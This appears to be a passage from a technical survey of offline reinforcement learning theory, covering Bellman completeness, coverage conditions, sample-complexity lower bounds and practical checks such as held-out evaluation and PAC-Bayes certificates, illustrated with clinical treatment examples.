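- **A value gap.** If the best action is better than every other action by at least Δ in every state, the loss is at most 2H/Δ times the largest Bellman error, for the best choice of λ. With ten stages, a gap of 0.1 and an error of 0.001, this is 0.2. In the four-function example the error is as large as the gap until the learner has about 1/Δ² records, so the bound is useless until then. The method works without knowing the gap, which an earlier method from 2022 required unless the learner could collect new data.
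- **Curvature.** A dose can vary continuously, so there is always another dose that is almost as good and no gap exists. It is enough that the value falls at a minimum rate as the dose moves away from the best one, and that similar doses have similar effects.
- **A penalty for departing from a reference policy.** With a smooth penalty, the optimal policy mixes actions, and its probabilities change only a little when the values change a little. A tiny error can therefore no longer flip the decision from u to v. The number of records then grows as 1/ε² instead of the 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, though the new bound measures the loss with the penalty included and the earlier one without it.

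A gap makes it possible to match the best policy, but not every policy that the records cover. Suppose u gives 0.1 more reward than v in every version of the example, whichever group it leads to. The learner quickly discovers this, but that no longer reveals which action leads to blue. In the versions where v leads to blue, the best policy takes u and then the right action at the red end state, which the records don't cover. They do cover the policy that takes v and then z, but the learner still can't match it without around √m records.

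Any one of several conditions is enough to control the estimation error, and each can be combined with any of the three above. One is completeness, and another is having a second class of functions that contains the ratio between the best policy's distribution and μ. Combining completeness with a penalty corresponds to Conservative Q-Learning, a popular practical method that lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records. Liu and colleagues give the first bound on the number of samples it needs beyond problems with a small table of states.

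The third condition is low Bellman rank, which means that the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. This makes exploration efficient, but it isn't enough for learning from an ordinary batch. The collector must draw many policies and record two independent transitions from each, and the best policy's vector must lie in directions that the collecting policies cover. Liu and colleagues prove that if either requirement is missing, no method can learn from a polynomial number of samples.

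## What the function class must be able to represent

Most of the bounds for Q-functions assume Bellman completeness, meaning that T maps every function in F to a function in F. Ordinary regression needs only realizability, which here means that F contains Q*. Completeness is a much more unusual requirement, and theorists have spent years studying whether a learner can do without it.

### Why a larger class can be worse

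The two-state problem that made LSTDQ fail illustrates the oddity. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so Q* is 0 in both states. The comparison below covers three function classes, each containing the one before, and assumes γ = 0.9 and unlimited records, split evenly between the two states.

| Class | Contains Q* | Complete | Fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
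| The zero function only | yes | yes | stays at 0 |
| Value w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, for any w | yes | no | diverges |
| Any value in each state | yes | yes | converges to 0 |

In the middle class, a function with weight w has the backup 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w in both states. No function in the class takes the same nonzero value in both states, so the regression cannot fit this backup exactly, and the least-squares fit has weight 1.08w. The weight grows by 8% per iteration and is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 iterations. Capping all values at Vmax = 10 stops the growth only when the weight reaches 5, and the learner then assigns a value of 10 to a state whose true value is 0. Jiang and Xie credit this kind of example to a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

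Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. T shrinks the largest difference between two functions but can increase their root-mean-square difference over the records. Regression never increases the root-mean-square difference but can increase the largest one. Starting from w = 1, T lowers the largest value from 2 to 1.8 but raises the root mean square from 1.58 to 1.80. The regression then lowers the root mean square to 1.71 but raises the largest value to 2.16. If the class is complete, the regression reproduces the backup exactly, so it does not increase the largest difference.

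In ordinary prediction, a practitioner whose model underfits can use a larger network, which can only bring the function class closer to the target. Completeness, however, also requires the class to represent the backup of every function added to it. Li notes that one extra function can break completeness, although learning with the larger class should hardly be more difficult. F can also contain the Q-functions of all policies without being complete. In the two-state problem, for example, the middle class contains the Q-function of the only policy but is not complete. Che points out that for linear classes neither condition implies the other.

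### Where completeness holds

Suppose a designer sorts states into groups and F consists of all functions that are constant within each group. Chen and Jiang prove that F is complete exactly when the grouping is a *bisimulation*, which means that states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

The condition is sufficient because the backup of a function that is constant on groups depends only on those rewards and probabilities. To see that it is also necessary, suppose two states in the same group violate it. If their rewards differ, the backup of the zero function differs between them. If their rewards are equal but their chances of moving to some group differ, then the backup differs for a function that equals a positive constant on that group and 0 elsewhere. In both cases the backup is not constant on the group containing the two states,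 so it lies outside the class.

Bisimulation is a much stronger condition than grouped states having equal values. Suppose one patient gets a reward of 0.45 and leaves, while another gets nothing now and 0.5 at the next visit, which is also worth 0.45 after discounting. A grouping that merges the two can still represent Q*, but it is not a bisimulation.

Completeness also holds for linear functions in a *linear MDP*, where the reward is linear in known features φ(s,a) and the probability of moving from (s,a) to s′ is the inner product of φ(s,a) with an unknown vector that depends on s′. The average of any function over the next state is then linear in φ(s,a), so T maps every function into the class. This severely restricts the environment, and a designer who can choose the features still can't control the dynamics, such as how patients respond to treatment.

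### Are Q* and good coverage enough?

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good data coverage and a function class containing the optimal value function are not enough for sample-efficient learning, but could not prove it. Lower bounds in statistics often use a family of problems whose size is exponential in the horizon. That approach fails here because a learner who knows the family can search it directly, and then needs a number of records that grows only with the logarithm of the family's size.

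Their other attempt hid each state from the learner and showed only the values that the functions in F assign to it. But if two states look the same, Q* is the same at both, so merging them does no harm. Given enough records of every state–action pair, the merged problem yields a good policy, so a hard example needs a huge number of states.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in which the process begins in a fixed state with two actions. Action 1 leads to an end state W. Action 2 leads to a random member of a set of *reachable* middle states. No policy can reach the other middle states. Each middle state leads to an end state, where the process stays and collects the same reward at every step. The reward is 1 in X, 0 in Y and a fixed amount in Z. There are two versions of the problem. The values in the table are for γ = 0.9.

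| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Reachable states lead to X (otherwise Y) with probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unreachable states lead to Z (otherwise Y) with probability | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The learner only has to find out which version it faces, and the wrong choice lowers the value by 1.01. An eighth of the records start in the first state, half in a middle state chosen uniformly, and the rest in W, X or Y. None starts in Z, which no policy can reach. C is 16.

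The class F needs only two functions, one per version. The reward in Z gives reachable and unreachable middle states the same value, so the functions do not depend on which states are reachable. Each is also the Q-function of every policy in its version, because actions matter only at the start.

In both versions, one in eight records of middle states leads to X, three in eight to Z and half to Y. The reward in Z would distinguish the versions, but it never appears in the data. A few dozen records of reachable states would also distinguish them, if the learner could pick those records out. To do that, it needs the same kind of match as in the four-function example by Liu and colleagues, in this case a middle state that appears once after action 2 and again as the start of another record. With on the order of √S records, the learner can find enough of these matches.

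Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed must grow at least as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. If the number of records n is at most (S−5)^(1/3)/20, every method has an average loss of at least γ²/(32(1−γ)) in some problem of the family, which is about 0.25 for γ = 0.9. A million records are too few once there are 8 × 10²¹ states, about as many as 73 yes/no entries in a patient's file can produce. C is 16 and F has two functions however large S is, so no bound in terms of C, the horizon and ln|F| alone can be true.

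Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*. The records of unreachable states are irrelevant to every policy, and deleting them would make the problem easy. A learner that could experiment could try both actions, and the number of trials it needed would not depend on S.

The class here is far from complete. In version 2, the backup of version 1's function is 4.5 at reachable middle states and 1.5 at unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. The logarithm of the number of such sets is about 0.56 times the number of middle states. The example also depends on random transitions. If transitions were deterministic, the variance term in the squared Bellman error would vanish, and minimising that error directly would work with realizability and coverage alone.

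### Records from a real policy

The example might seem contrived because hospitals do not record visits by patients in impossible states, so Foster and colleagues give a second one in which every record comes from a policy. They replace Z with another layer of middle states, whose unreachable-looking part leads to another layer, and so on. Each added layer halves the chance of reaching Z, so its reward almost never appears. The number of records must then grow as the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). The last term is only 1,024 for γ = 0.9, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for the running example, but that term is about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99.

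These records come only from the first two steps of an episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction for off-policy evaluation, where F must contain the Q-function of the evaluated policy. If F gives two states the same values and no state appears twice in the records, a learner can only treat the two as one. This creates an aggregated problem, whose transitions average over the merged states in the proportions found in the records, and the relevant coverage is coverage in that problem.

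That can be far worse than the real coverage. Suppose patients move among three states over 50 stages. Action a moves a patient from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to itself. Under action b, a patient stays in the same state with probability ½ and otherwise moves to state 3. Patients start in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 49%, 1% and 50%. The logging policy nearly always takes b, the policy under evaluation always takes a, and F cannot distinguish state 1 from state 2.

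In reality the evaluated policy is in state 3 from the third stage on, and that state has plenty of records. But the lumped group consists mostly of state 1, from which action a leads back into the group. In the aggregated problem, the policy therefore stays in the group with probability at least 49/52 at every stage, and the probability that it is still there at the last stage is at least 2.7%. In the records, the group's probability at that stage is about 2⁻⁵⁰. The ratio of these two probabilities is at least 3 × 10¹³, while the true C is on the order of 50³ = 125,000.

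Jia and colleagues turn any such example into a family of problems in which each original state appears in a huge number of different forms. F has two functions and C keeps its order of magnitude, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to the aggregated ratio.

Whole trajectories would make these problems easy to solve, so the last part of the proof inserts many copies of each stage, similar to the extra layers in the four-function example. In the copies, action a leaves the state unchanged and action b replaces it with a fresh draw from the recorded distribution. The logging policy chooses between a and b by coin flip, so after 20 copies the chance that it has never chosen b is about one in a million. A trajectory then carries almost no more information than unconnected transitions. The evaluated policy always takes a, so the copies don't change its state. With the copies,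 C is at most of order H⁵, and evaluation still requires a number of trajectories exponential in H.

Better results are possible when F contains more than one policy's Q-function. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024), trajectories are enough to find a good policy if C is bounded and every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features. The learner skips states where the choice of action makes little difference, and counts the rewards collected on the way to the next important state as one reward. The resulting problem is approximately a linear MDP, so completeness need not be assumed separately. Skipping requires trajectories because single transitions do not record everything that happens before the next important state.

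In Foster and colleagues' first problem, no action matters after the first, so this learner would skip every middle state and read the end state. The general guarantee is less practical because it requires, up to logarithmic factors, C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories, which is 10¹⁵ when C, H and d are all 10 and ε is 1. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

### Linear features and weaker coverage

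For linear classes, a weaker notion of coverage requires only that the records vary in every direction of feature space. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in 2020 that learning under this condition can require a number of records exponential in the horizon, even when every policy's Q-function is linear in the features.

Errors can grow at each step. Suppose the records cover d perpendicular features of length 1 equally, and each leads to a state whose feature vector also has length 1 and points equally in all d directions. No record starts in that state. If each of the d weights is too high by e, the prediction there is too high by √d · e, and so is every weight in the next regression. With d = 10, ten such steps turn an error of 0.00001 at the end into an error of 1 at the start. Detecting a difference of 0.00001 in noisy rewards takes around 10¹⁰ records.

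In a discounted problem, even infinite data may not be enough to learn a Q-function that the function class can represent, as Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed in 2020 with a two-state example. Suppose state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which repeats forever with an unknown reward. If the states have features 0.9 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a linear function with one weight can represent the Q-function for any reward in state 2. Data from state 1 cover the only feature direction well, yet they are consistent with every weight.

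C is infinite in this example because no record starts in state 2. Foster and colleagues therefore interpret these results, unlike their own, as failures of coverage.

### Assuming a class of models

If the learner has a finite class of models (full descriptions of rewards and transition probabilities) that contains the true one, no further condition on representation is needed. Chen and Jiang prove this with the minimax method. They let F contain the Q* of every model, and let the second class G contain the Bellman backup of each function in F under each model. F then contains the true Q*, and G contains the true backup of every function in F.

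With a million models, F has at most a million functions and G at most a trillion. A G with a trillion functions requires about 45% more records than a G with a million.

Jiang and Xie describe a similar construction with a single class. The learner starts with one function, adds that function's backups under every model, then adds the backups of those, and so on. After k rounds, the class misses completeness by at most γ^k · Vmax. For γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring this bound below 0.1, but the logarithm of the class size is then about 600.

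The weakness of this approach is that a class of models is usually much larger than a class of value functions, because a model describes everything that can happen, including details that don't affect the return. In Foster and colleagues' problem, there is one model for every possible set of reachable states, so the number of records the guarantee requires again grows with S.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

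*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) assumes only that F contains Q*, but makes a stronger coverage assumption. Its method builds on regression onto functions that are constant on groups. This regression averages within each group, which never increases the largest difference between two functions. Applying T and then the regression therefore still shrinks this difference, and if the grouping can represent Q*, then Q* is the only fixed point. This is why merging the two patients worth 0.45 is harmless with enough data, even though the class is not complete.

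The functions in an arbitrary class F need not be constant on a few groups of state–action pairs. But any two functions f and f′ in F define a manageable grouping, in which two state–action pairs belong together if f gives them the same rounded value and f′ does too. The *batch value-function tournament* uses these groupings.

1. For each ordered pair f and f′ in F, form this grouping.
2. Apply one regression step to f within the grouping and measure how far f moves.
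3. Choose the f whose largest movement, over all f′, is smallest.

Q* moves very little in any comparison, because every grouping it takes part in can represent it. A function far from Q* moves a lot in its comparison with Q*. Comparisons that do not involve Q* may give meaningless results, but they cannot prevent a bad function from being eliminated or cause Q* to be eliminated.

For a loss of 1 in the running example, the rounding must be fine enough to give each grouping about 640 million groups. The number of records needed for a loss of ε · Vmax is of order C² · ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). With ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ records, compared with 1.7 × 10⁸ from the corresponding formula for fitted Q-iteration with a complete class. A class of a million functions also requires 10¹² comparisons, so the method is practical only for short lists of candidates.

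C also has a stricter meaning here. The probability of any next state, after any state and action, must be at most a constant times that next state's share of the records, and every action must have a minimum probability in every state. Foster and colleagues' problem violates this condition because Z often follows an unreachable state but never starts a record. Jia and colleagues adapt the tournament to evaluation and replace the condition with their aggregated ratio C̄, which is never larger than C. Their bound is C̄ · H⁶ · ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴, up to a constant. The exponential cases are therefore exactly those in which C̄ is exponential.

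### Assuming a class of density ratios

Xie and Jiang's earlier work avoids completeness by using a weighted average of Bellman errors, with a second class W that can represent the ratio between a policy's distribution and μ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) also aims to avoid completeness, but without requiring the records to cover every policy. Choosing W requires prior knowledge as well. In Foster and colleagues' problem, the ratio for a policy that takes action 2 is positive at reachable middle states and 0 at the others, so W would need one function for every possible reachable set.

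Van der Laan and Kallus recently used the ratio to repair fitted Q-evaluation itself. They leave the targets unchanged and multiply each record's squared error by the ratio between the evaluated policy's discounted state–action distribution and μ. This distribution has its own discount β, and its starting states come from the records. By definition, it is at least β times the distribution one step later under the policy, so averaging over the next state can increase a mean square under it by a factor of at most 1/β. A backup therefore multiplies root-mean-square distances by at most γ/√β, and regression onto a convex class cannot increase them. The natural choice β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or 0.949 for γ = 0.9.

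In the two-state problem, the weights are 0.1 for records from state 1 and 1.9 for those from state 2. The function's coefficient shrinks by about 9% per iteration instead of growing by 8%, and after 100 iterations it is below a ten-thousandth of its starting value. If F does not contain the policy's Q-function, the limit differs from it by at most 1/(1−√γ) = 19.5 times the error of the best function in F. A larger β lowers this factor but can make the weights more variable.

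The learner has to estimate the weights, and *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) gives a method. The policy's discounted distribution equals 1−γ times its starting distribution plus γ times the distribution reached by following the policy for one more step from it. The method repeatedly refits the weights to this equation, using the recorded next states. Each exact step brings them closer to the true weights in relative entropy, a measure of distance between distributions, up to the approximation error of the class. This improvement requires no counterpart of completeness.

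Together, the two methods need only one class that contains the Q-function and another that contains the ratio, plus coverage of the evaluated policy. They evaluate a given policy rather than search for the best one. The proof also needs a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

When the records cover only part of a policy, the 2026 method can count just the rewards before the first uncovered state–action pair. Because rewards are nonnegative, this gives a lower bound on the return. The method also gives the share of the policy's discounted distribution that it counted. If the policy always prescribes an unused drug at the third visit and γ = 0.9, this share is 19%.

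### What partial completeness costs

Bounds for function classes that are not Bellman complete usually add a term for the inherent Bellman error, which more data does not reduce. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, replaces this additive term with a multiplicative factor in bounds for evaluating a fixed policy.

With unlimited data and F as its own second class, the minimax method minimises the squared Bellman error of f minus the squared distance from Tf to the nearest function in F. Since f is itself in F, that distance is never larger than the Bellman error. Suppose that, for every f, the distance is at most a fraction β < 1 of the Bellman error (this β is unrelated to the discount above). The objective is then at least 1−β² times the squared Bellman error, so a small objective guarantees a small Bellman error. The distance is largest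 for functions far from the policy's Q-function and shrinks as the learner approaches it. If F contains the Q-function, more data can therefore always reduce the error.

In the two-state problem, β is 0.976, so the squared Bellman error may be as much as 21 times the objective. The objective's minimum is still at weight 0, so the minimax method finds the right answer where fitted Q-iteration diverges. If a third of the records came from state 1, as in the case where LSTDQ failed, β would be 1 and the minimax method would fail too.

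*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) pursues a weaker goal, calibration, which in general requires only that predictions be right on average over cases that receive the same prediction. Its calibration guarantees do not assume completeness. The inherent Bellman error does appear in the bound for improving an estimate with targets built from the learner's own predictions, but not in a bound for targets built from observed returns.

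Foster and colleagues' problem has β = 1. In version 2, the function for version 1 gives every middle state a value of 2.25. Its backup is 4.5 on a quarter of these states and 1.5 on the rest, which averages 2.25. Of the two functions in F, the closer one to this backup is therefore the version 1 function itself, which is wrong in version 2. Its minimax objective is 0, and fitted Q-iteration that starts from this function never leaves it, however many records it has.

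## What a user can check, and how large the bounds are in practice

A hospital with a million recorded transitions and a policy learned by fitted Q-iteration knows n, γ and δ. The bound on the policy's loss also depends on other quantities, and the hospital can determine only some of them from its records.

| Input | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| Concentrability C | Calculate a lower bound, and an upper bound if it knows the logging probabilities |
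| Bellman completeness, small Bellman error | Refute, but not confirm |
| Exact minimisation of the loss | Ensure for linear functions, assume for networks |
| Size of the class F | Calculate, but the bound for a network is useless |
| No hidden causes of past decisions | Test in part, assume the rest |
| Future patients respond like past ones | Test within the records, assume afterwards |

### Coverage

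The hospital can't calculate C, because that would require knowing how patients respond to sequences of treatments that nobody has tried. But records from the first visit give a lower bound, because no policy has influenced the state yet. If a tenth of those records show drug B, C is at least 10.

The ratio can be bounded above if past doctors randomised treatments with known probabilities. For a state-action pair at visit h, it is the average importance weight of the trajectories that lead to the pair, so it is at most C_A^h, where C_A is the largest ratio of action probabilities. For two drugs assigned by coin flip, this bound is 8 at the third visit and 32 at the fifth, which is usable in a short clinical trial. At the fiftieth visit it is about 10¹⁵, so the hospital has to assume a smaller bound.

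### Why the records cannot confirm a small Bellman error

Jiang and Xie note that no one can estimate the Bellman error from single next states without further assumptions. They cite an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which two processes produce the same records. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the processes are as follows.

- **Process 1.** State A gives 0.5 and leads to B. With equal probability, B either gives 0 and repeats or gives 1 and leads back to A.
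- **Process 2.** State A gives 0.5 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. B always gives 1 and leads to A. B′ always gives 0 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability.

Suppose the records do not distinguish B from B′. Both processes then produce an A followed by a run of Bs, all with reward 0 except the last, and each run length is as common in one process as in the other. Now take the function that is 5 everywhere, with γ = 0.9. Its Bellman error is 0 in process 1. In process 2, its backup is 5.5 at B and 4.5 at B′, so its mean squared Bellman error is ⅔ · 0.25 ≈ 0.17, and no number of records can show which of the two errors is correct.

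If the records contain something that separates B from B′, a richer regression can find it. The user computes targets from the function f, fits a function from a large class to them on one half of the records, and compares its loss with that of f on the other half. Up to sampling error, the Bellman error of f is at least the loss of f minus the loss of the fitted function. In process 2, f has a loss of 0.17 and a regression that uses the distinction has a loss of 0, so the difference equals the whole Bellman error. If the regression can't make the distinction, the difference is 0, which doesn't show that the Bellman error is small.

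The same comparison tests the regressions inside fitted Q-iteration. If a larger network predicts the targets better on held-out records, the fitted function differs from Tf by at least that margin, so either completeness does not hold or the training failed.

### Networks as function classes

The five-step proof for one regression uses the minimiser only to conclude that its empirical loss is no larger than that of Tf. Suppose training stops at a loss 0.05 above that of Tf, on a scale where a squared error can reach 100. With a complete class and a million transitions, the bound on the root-mean-square error then rises from 0.18 to 0.32, and the bound on the policy's loss rises in proportion. The user cannot measure this gap because Tf is unknown. Training again from other initial weights may find a better fit, but it can't show that no better fit exists. Least squares over linear functions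 does not have this problem.

A network large enough to fit every target exactly always meets the requirement, but its function class is very large. A small network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has 71,425 weights. At 32 bits per weight, ln|F| is about 1.6 million, compared with 14 for a class of a million functions. With a million transitions, the bound on the regression error is 77, on a scale of 10. Guaranteeing a policy loss of at most 1 would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ transitions, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ for the class of a million functions.

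Learning theorists have smaller complexity measures for neural networks in ordinary prediction, where the labels are independent of each other. According to Jiang and Xie, these measures have proved difficult to use in place of the union bound over the targets of fitted Q-iteration.

### Hidden causes and changing conditions

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives an example of the hidden causes that bias estimates from medical records. Some diabetes models use a measure of blood sugar as the state and leave out kidney function, which affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's later health.

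Part of this problem is testable. If the recorded state is complete enough to be Markovian, earlier visits should not help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou check this using the residuals of a regression. They prove, under regularity conditions, that if the Markov property holds, any hidden cause that affects treatment must be *memoryless*, meaning that its value at each visit depends on the past only through the current recorded state. A patient's social circumstances would usually not be memoryless, because they persist. If the test shows that earlier visits do help to predict the next state, the analyst can add them to the state, though this makes the estimates noisier, or collect better measurements.

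Memoryless hidden causes can pass the test and still bias the estimates, so the analyst has to assume a limit on their strength. Suppose half of the patients in some state received drug B, and 60% of those recovered. Suppose also that the hidden cause can at most double or halve a patient's odds of receiving B, so the true probability was between ⅓ and ⅔. Each recorded B patient then stands for between 0.75 and 1.5 patients. If each patient who recovered stands for 0.75, the true recovery rate under B is 0.45. If each patient who did not recover stands for 0.75, it is 0.70. More records do not narrow this interval. To choose the limit, Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for example, an unrecorded variable is very unlikely to matter more than smoking.

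Conditions can also change after the data are collected. If 1% of the transitions from every state then lead to different states than before, each step can change later value by at most 0.01 · 0.9 · 10 = 0.09, so the return of any policy can change by up to 0.9 over a horizon of 10. The hospital can check whether last year's records differ from earlier ones, but it can only make assumptions about next year's patients.

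### Theoretical sample sizes and what deep learning needed

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares five theoretical sample sizes with the amount of experience that two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find an optimal policy. Both algorithms learn by trial and error, so the comparison is about exploration rather than batch data. The 155 test problems were shortened Atari games, levels from a benchmark of procedurally generated games, and small grid worlds, all with deterministic transitions. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan listed every state of each problem, in some cases more than 100 million, so they could calculate the bounds exactly. Within five million steps, PPO solved 95 problems and DQN 117.

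The table shows PPO's results on the problems it solved. The middle column is the median factor by which the bound and the actual requirement differed, and the last is the rank correlation between them.

| Sample size based on | Median factor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The number of action sequences (worst case) | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.24 |
| How long random play takes to try every state and action | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 0.35 |
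| How many steps ahead the learner must plan, ignoring later rewards | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 0.69 |
| States × actions × horizon | 20 | 0.26 |
| The effective horizon | 31 | 0.81 |

The last row is the paper's own measure, the *effective horizon*. It is based on a learner that tries every sequence of the next k actions and evaluates each one by playing at random to the end of the episode m times. If A is the number of actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which this learner finds the optimal policy. The effective horizon is often short because, to the researchers' surprise, it is usually optimal to take the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. This was true in 104 of the 155 problems, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved.

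For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives a sample requirement of about 10²⁵ steps. Using the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, lowers the requirement to about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

A user can't calculate the effective horizon for a new problem, because that requires a complete table of the environment. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the effective horizon to random transitions.

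*Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) tested batch learning on features from networks already trained on the same task. Errors still grew substantially, and learning was stable only when the data were very close to what the target policy would have produced. The features were good enough to do well at the task, so this is consistent with the theoretical result that being able to represent the right function is not enough. Users can at least detect the worst failures by looking for predicted values below 0 or above Vmax, which are impossible when rewards are between 0 and 1.

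The algorithms used in practice also differ from those in the theorems. Jiang and Xie point out that practical versions of pessimism often calculate the bonus from a network's last layer, which invalidates the guarantee. Other algorithms penalise the learned policy for departing from the logging policy. This limits the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at each step, but a ratio of 1.5 at each of 50 steps multiplies to about 600 million over a trajectory.

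### Testing the final policy on held-out records

A user can avoid most of these questions by holding out some records, training on the rest, and using the held-out records to estimate the final policy's return. The policy is fixed before anyone looks at those records, so the estimate needs no union bound over the training class. For importance sampling over 10 stages with two randomised drugs, the earlier calculation gave a requirement of 1.7 million trajectories for a class of a million policies. For a single policy, the logarithm falls from 16.8 to 3.0 and the requirement falls to about 310,000, which still includes the coverage factor of 1,024.

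Suppose 10,000 held-out patients received drugs by coin flip at every visit. Only patients whose prescriptions all match the policy's choices count towards the estimate. The table gives the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Visits | Patients who match | Margin, as a share of the range of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | ±0.02 |
| 3 | 1,250 | ±0.04 |
| 10 | about 10 | ±0.43 |

The interval bounds one policy's average return for patients like those in the records, but it does not bound the gap between that policy and the best one. A user can also estimate past doctors' average return directly from the records and compare the two. If the policy averages 0.62 in the one-visit case and the doctors 0.55, splitting δ between the two estimates gives a lower bound of 0.034 on the improvement. A hospital may find this more useful than a bound on suboptimality.

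With many visits, the user has to use fitted Q-evaluation, whose guarantee again depends on completeness and C. Its settings, such as the size of the network, also need tuning, and Jiang and Xie note that there is no simple held-out score for choosing them.

### Choosing among a few candidates

Selecting from a short list of policies adds little to the margin of error if the user can evaluate each one. In the one-visit trial, the margin rises from 0.019 for a single policy to 0.026 for twenty candidates, and the policy with the highest estimate is within 0.052 of the best of the twenty.

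Selecting among value functions is harder. Jiang and Xie consider a user with two candidates, one of which is exactly the Q-function of the policy under evaluation. The minimax method needs a second class that contains the backups of both, but the tournament method works without one.

Jiang and Xie also point to a simpler procedure, published by Pai Liu and colleagues in 2025, that uses the two candidates as the two features of LSTDQ. If f is the true Q-function, the errors f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π(s′)) average to zero, even when each is multiplied by either candidate's value.

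The two-state chain without rewards shows when this works. The candidates are the true function, which is 0 everywhere, and a wrong one with values 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The wrong function's errors are −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. If the records are split evenly between the states, the average product of error and value is −0.2, so the test rejects the wrong function. If a third of the records come from state 1, the average is 0 and the test cannot distinguish the candidates. LSTDQ also has no unique solution with this mixture. A short list therefore removes the problem of a large class, but the data must still provide a form of coverage.

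Pai Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to test such selection methods. They compute candidate value functions in copies of a simulator with altered physics, so they know how wrong each candidate is.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds apply to a randomised policy, meaning a distribution ρ over policies from which the user draws one. The user fixes another distribution, the prior, before seeing the data. The bound replaces the logarithm of the class size with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between ρ and the prior, which measures how far ρ has moved from the prior. If the prior is uniform over a million policies and ρ puts all its weight on one, KL is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, the same as the logarithm in the union bound. If ρ is uniform over a thousand of them, KL is 6.9. Steier reports that in one-stage problems the gain over uniform bounds is largest when the class is large and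 its good policies lie close together.

The basic inequality assumes independent samples. In robotics, one way to obtain them is to treat a whole environment, such as a furnished room, as one sample. Suppose a randomised navigation policy fails in 10% of 1,000 training rooms and its KL divergence from the prior is 10. With 95% confidence, the standard bound limits its failure rate to about 16% in new rooms drawn from the same source as the training rooms.

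Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trained policies for five simulated walking and running robots, each for up to 300,000 steps. They then froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes. A second network learned to predict the policy's return from the states it visited, and the certificate bounds the squared error of those predictions. To tighten the bound, they split the episodes into six groups of increasing size. The distribution fitted on each group serves as the prior for the next, so the penalty at each stage covers only the change from the previous distribution. This made the bounds about as tight as those that simpler PAC-Bayes methods gave with twice as much data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bound and the error on 100 new episodes was above 0.9 in almost all environments.

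This certificate is narrow, since a policy that always falls over at once can earn an excellent one by having a very predictable return. The proof also treats the recorded states as independent, even though many come from the same episode. Tasdighi and colleagues reduce the correlation by keeping only every third or fifth state. With 1,000-step episodes, keeping every fifth state gives 20,000 samples from 100 episodes. If only the episodes are independent, a margin that shrinks as 1/√n should be up to 14 times as wide.

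Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound the return itself. For rewards between 0 and 1 and T long trajectories, the average return of the randomised policy is, with probability at least 1−δ, at least its estimated return minus

√( τ · (KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T · (1−γ²)) ).

Here τ measures how slowly the process becomes independent of its past. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds were derived through the Bellman error, and the amount of data they require grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, a factor of 10⁸ when γ = 0.99. With this bound, the amount of data required grows only as 1/(1−γ), a factor of 100.

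The result depends heavily on τ, which the user has to estimate. With γ = 0.99 (so returns can reach 100), 10,000 trajectories, a KL of 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 if τ is 10 and 23 if τ is 1,000. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays, and they acknowledge that an underestimate makes the certified margin too small. Treating each trajectory as a single independent sample would avoid τ. The same derivation then gives a margin of 10, which is smaller than theirs whenever τ exceeds 199.

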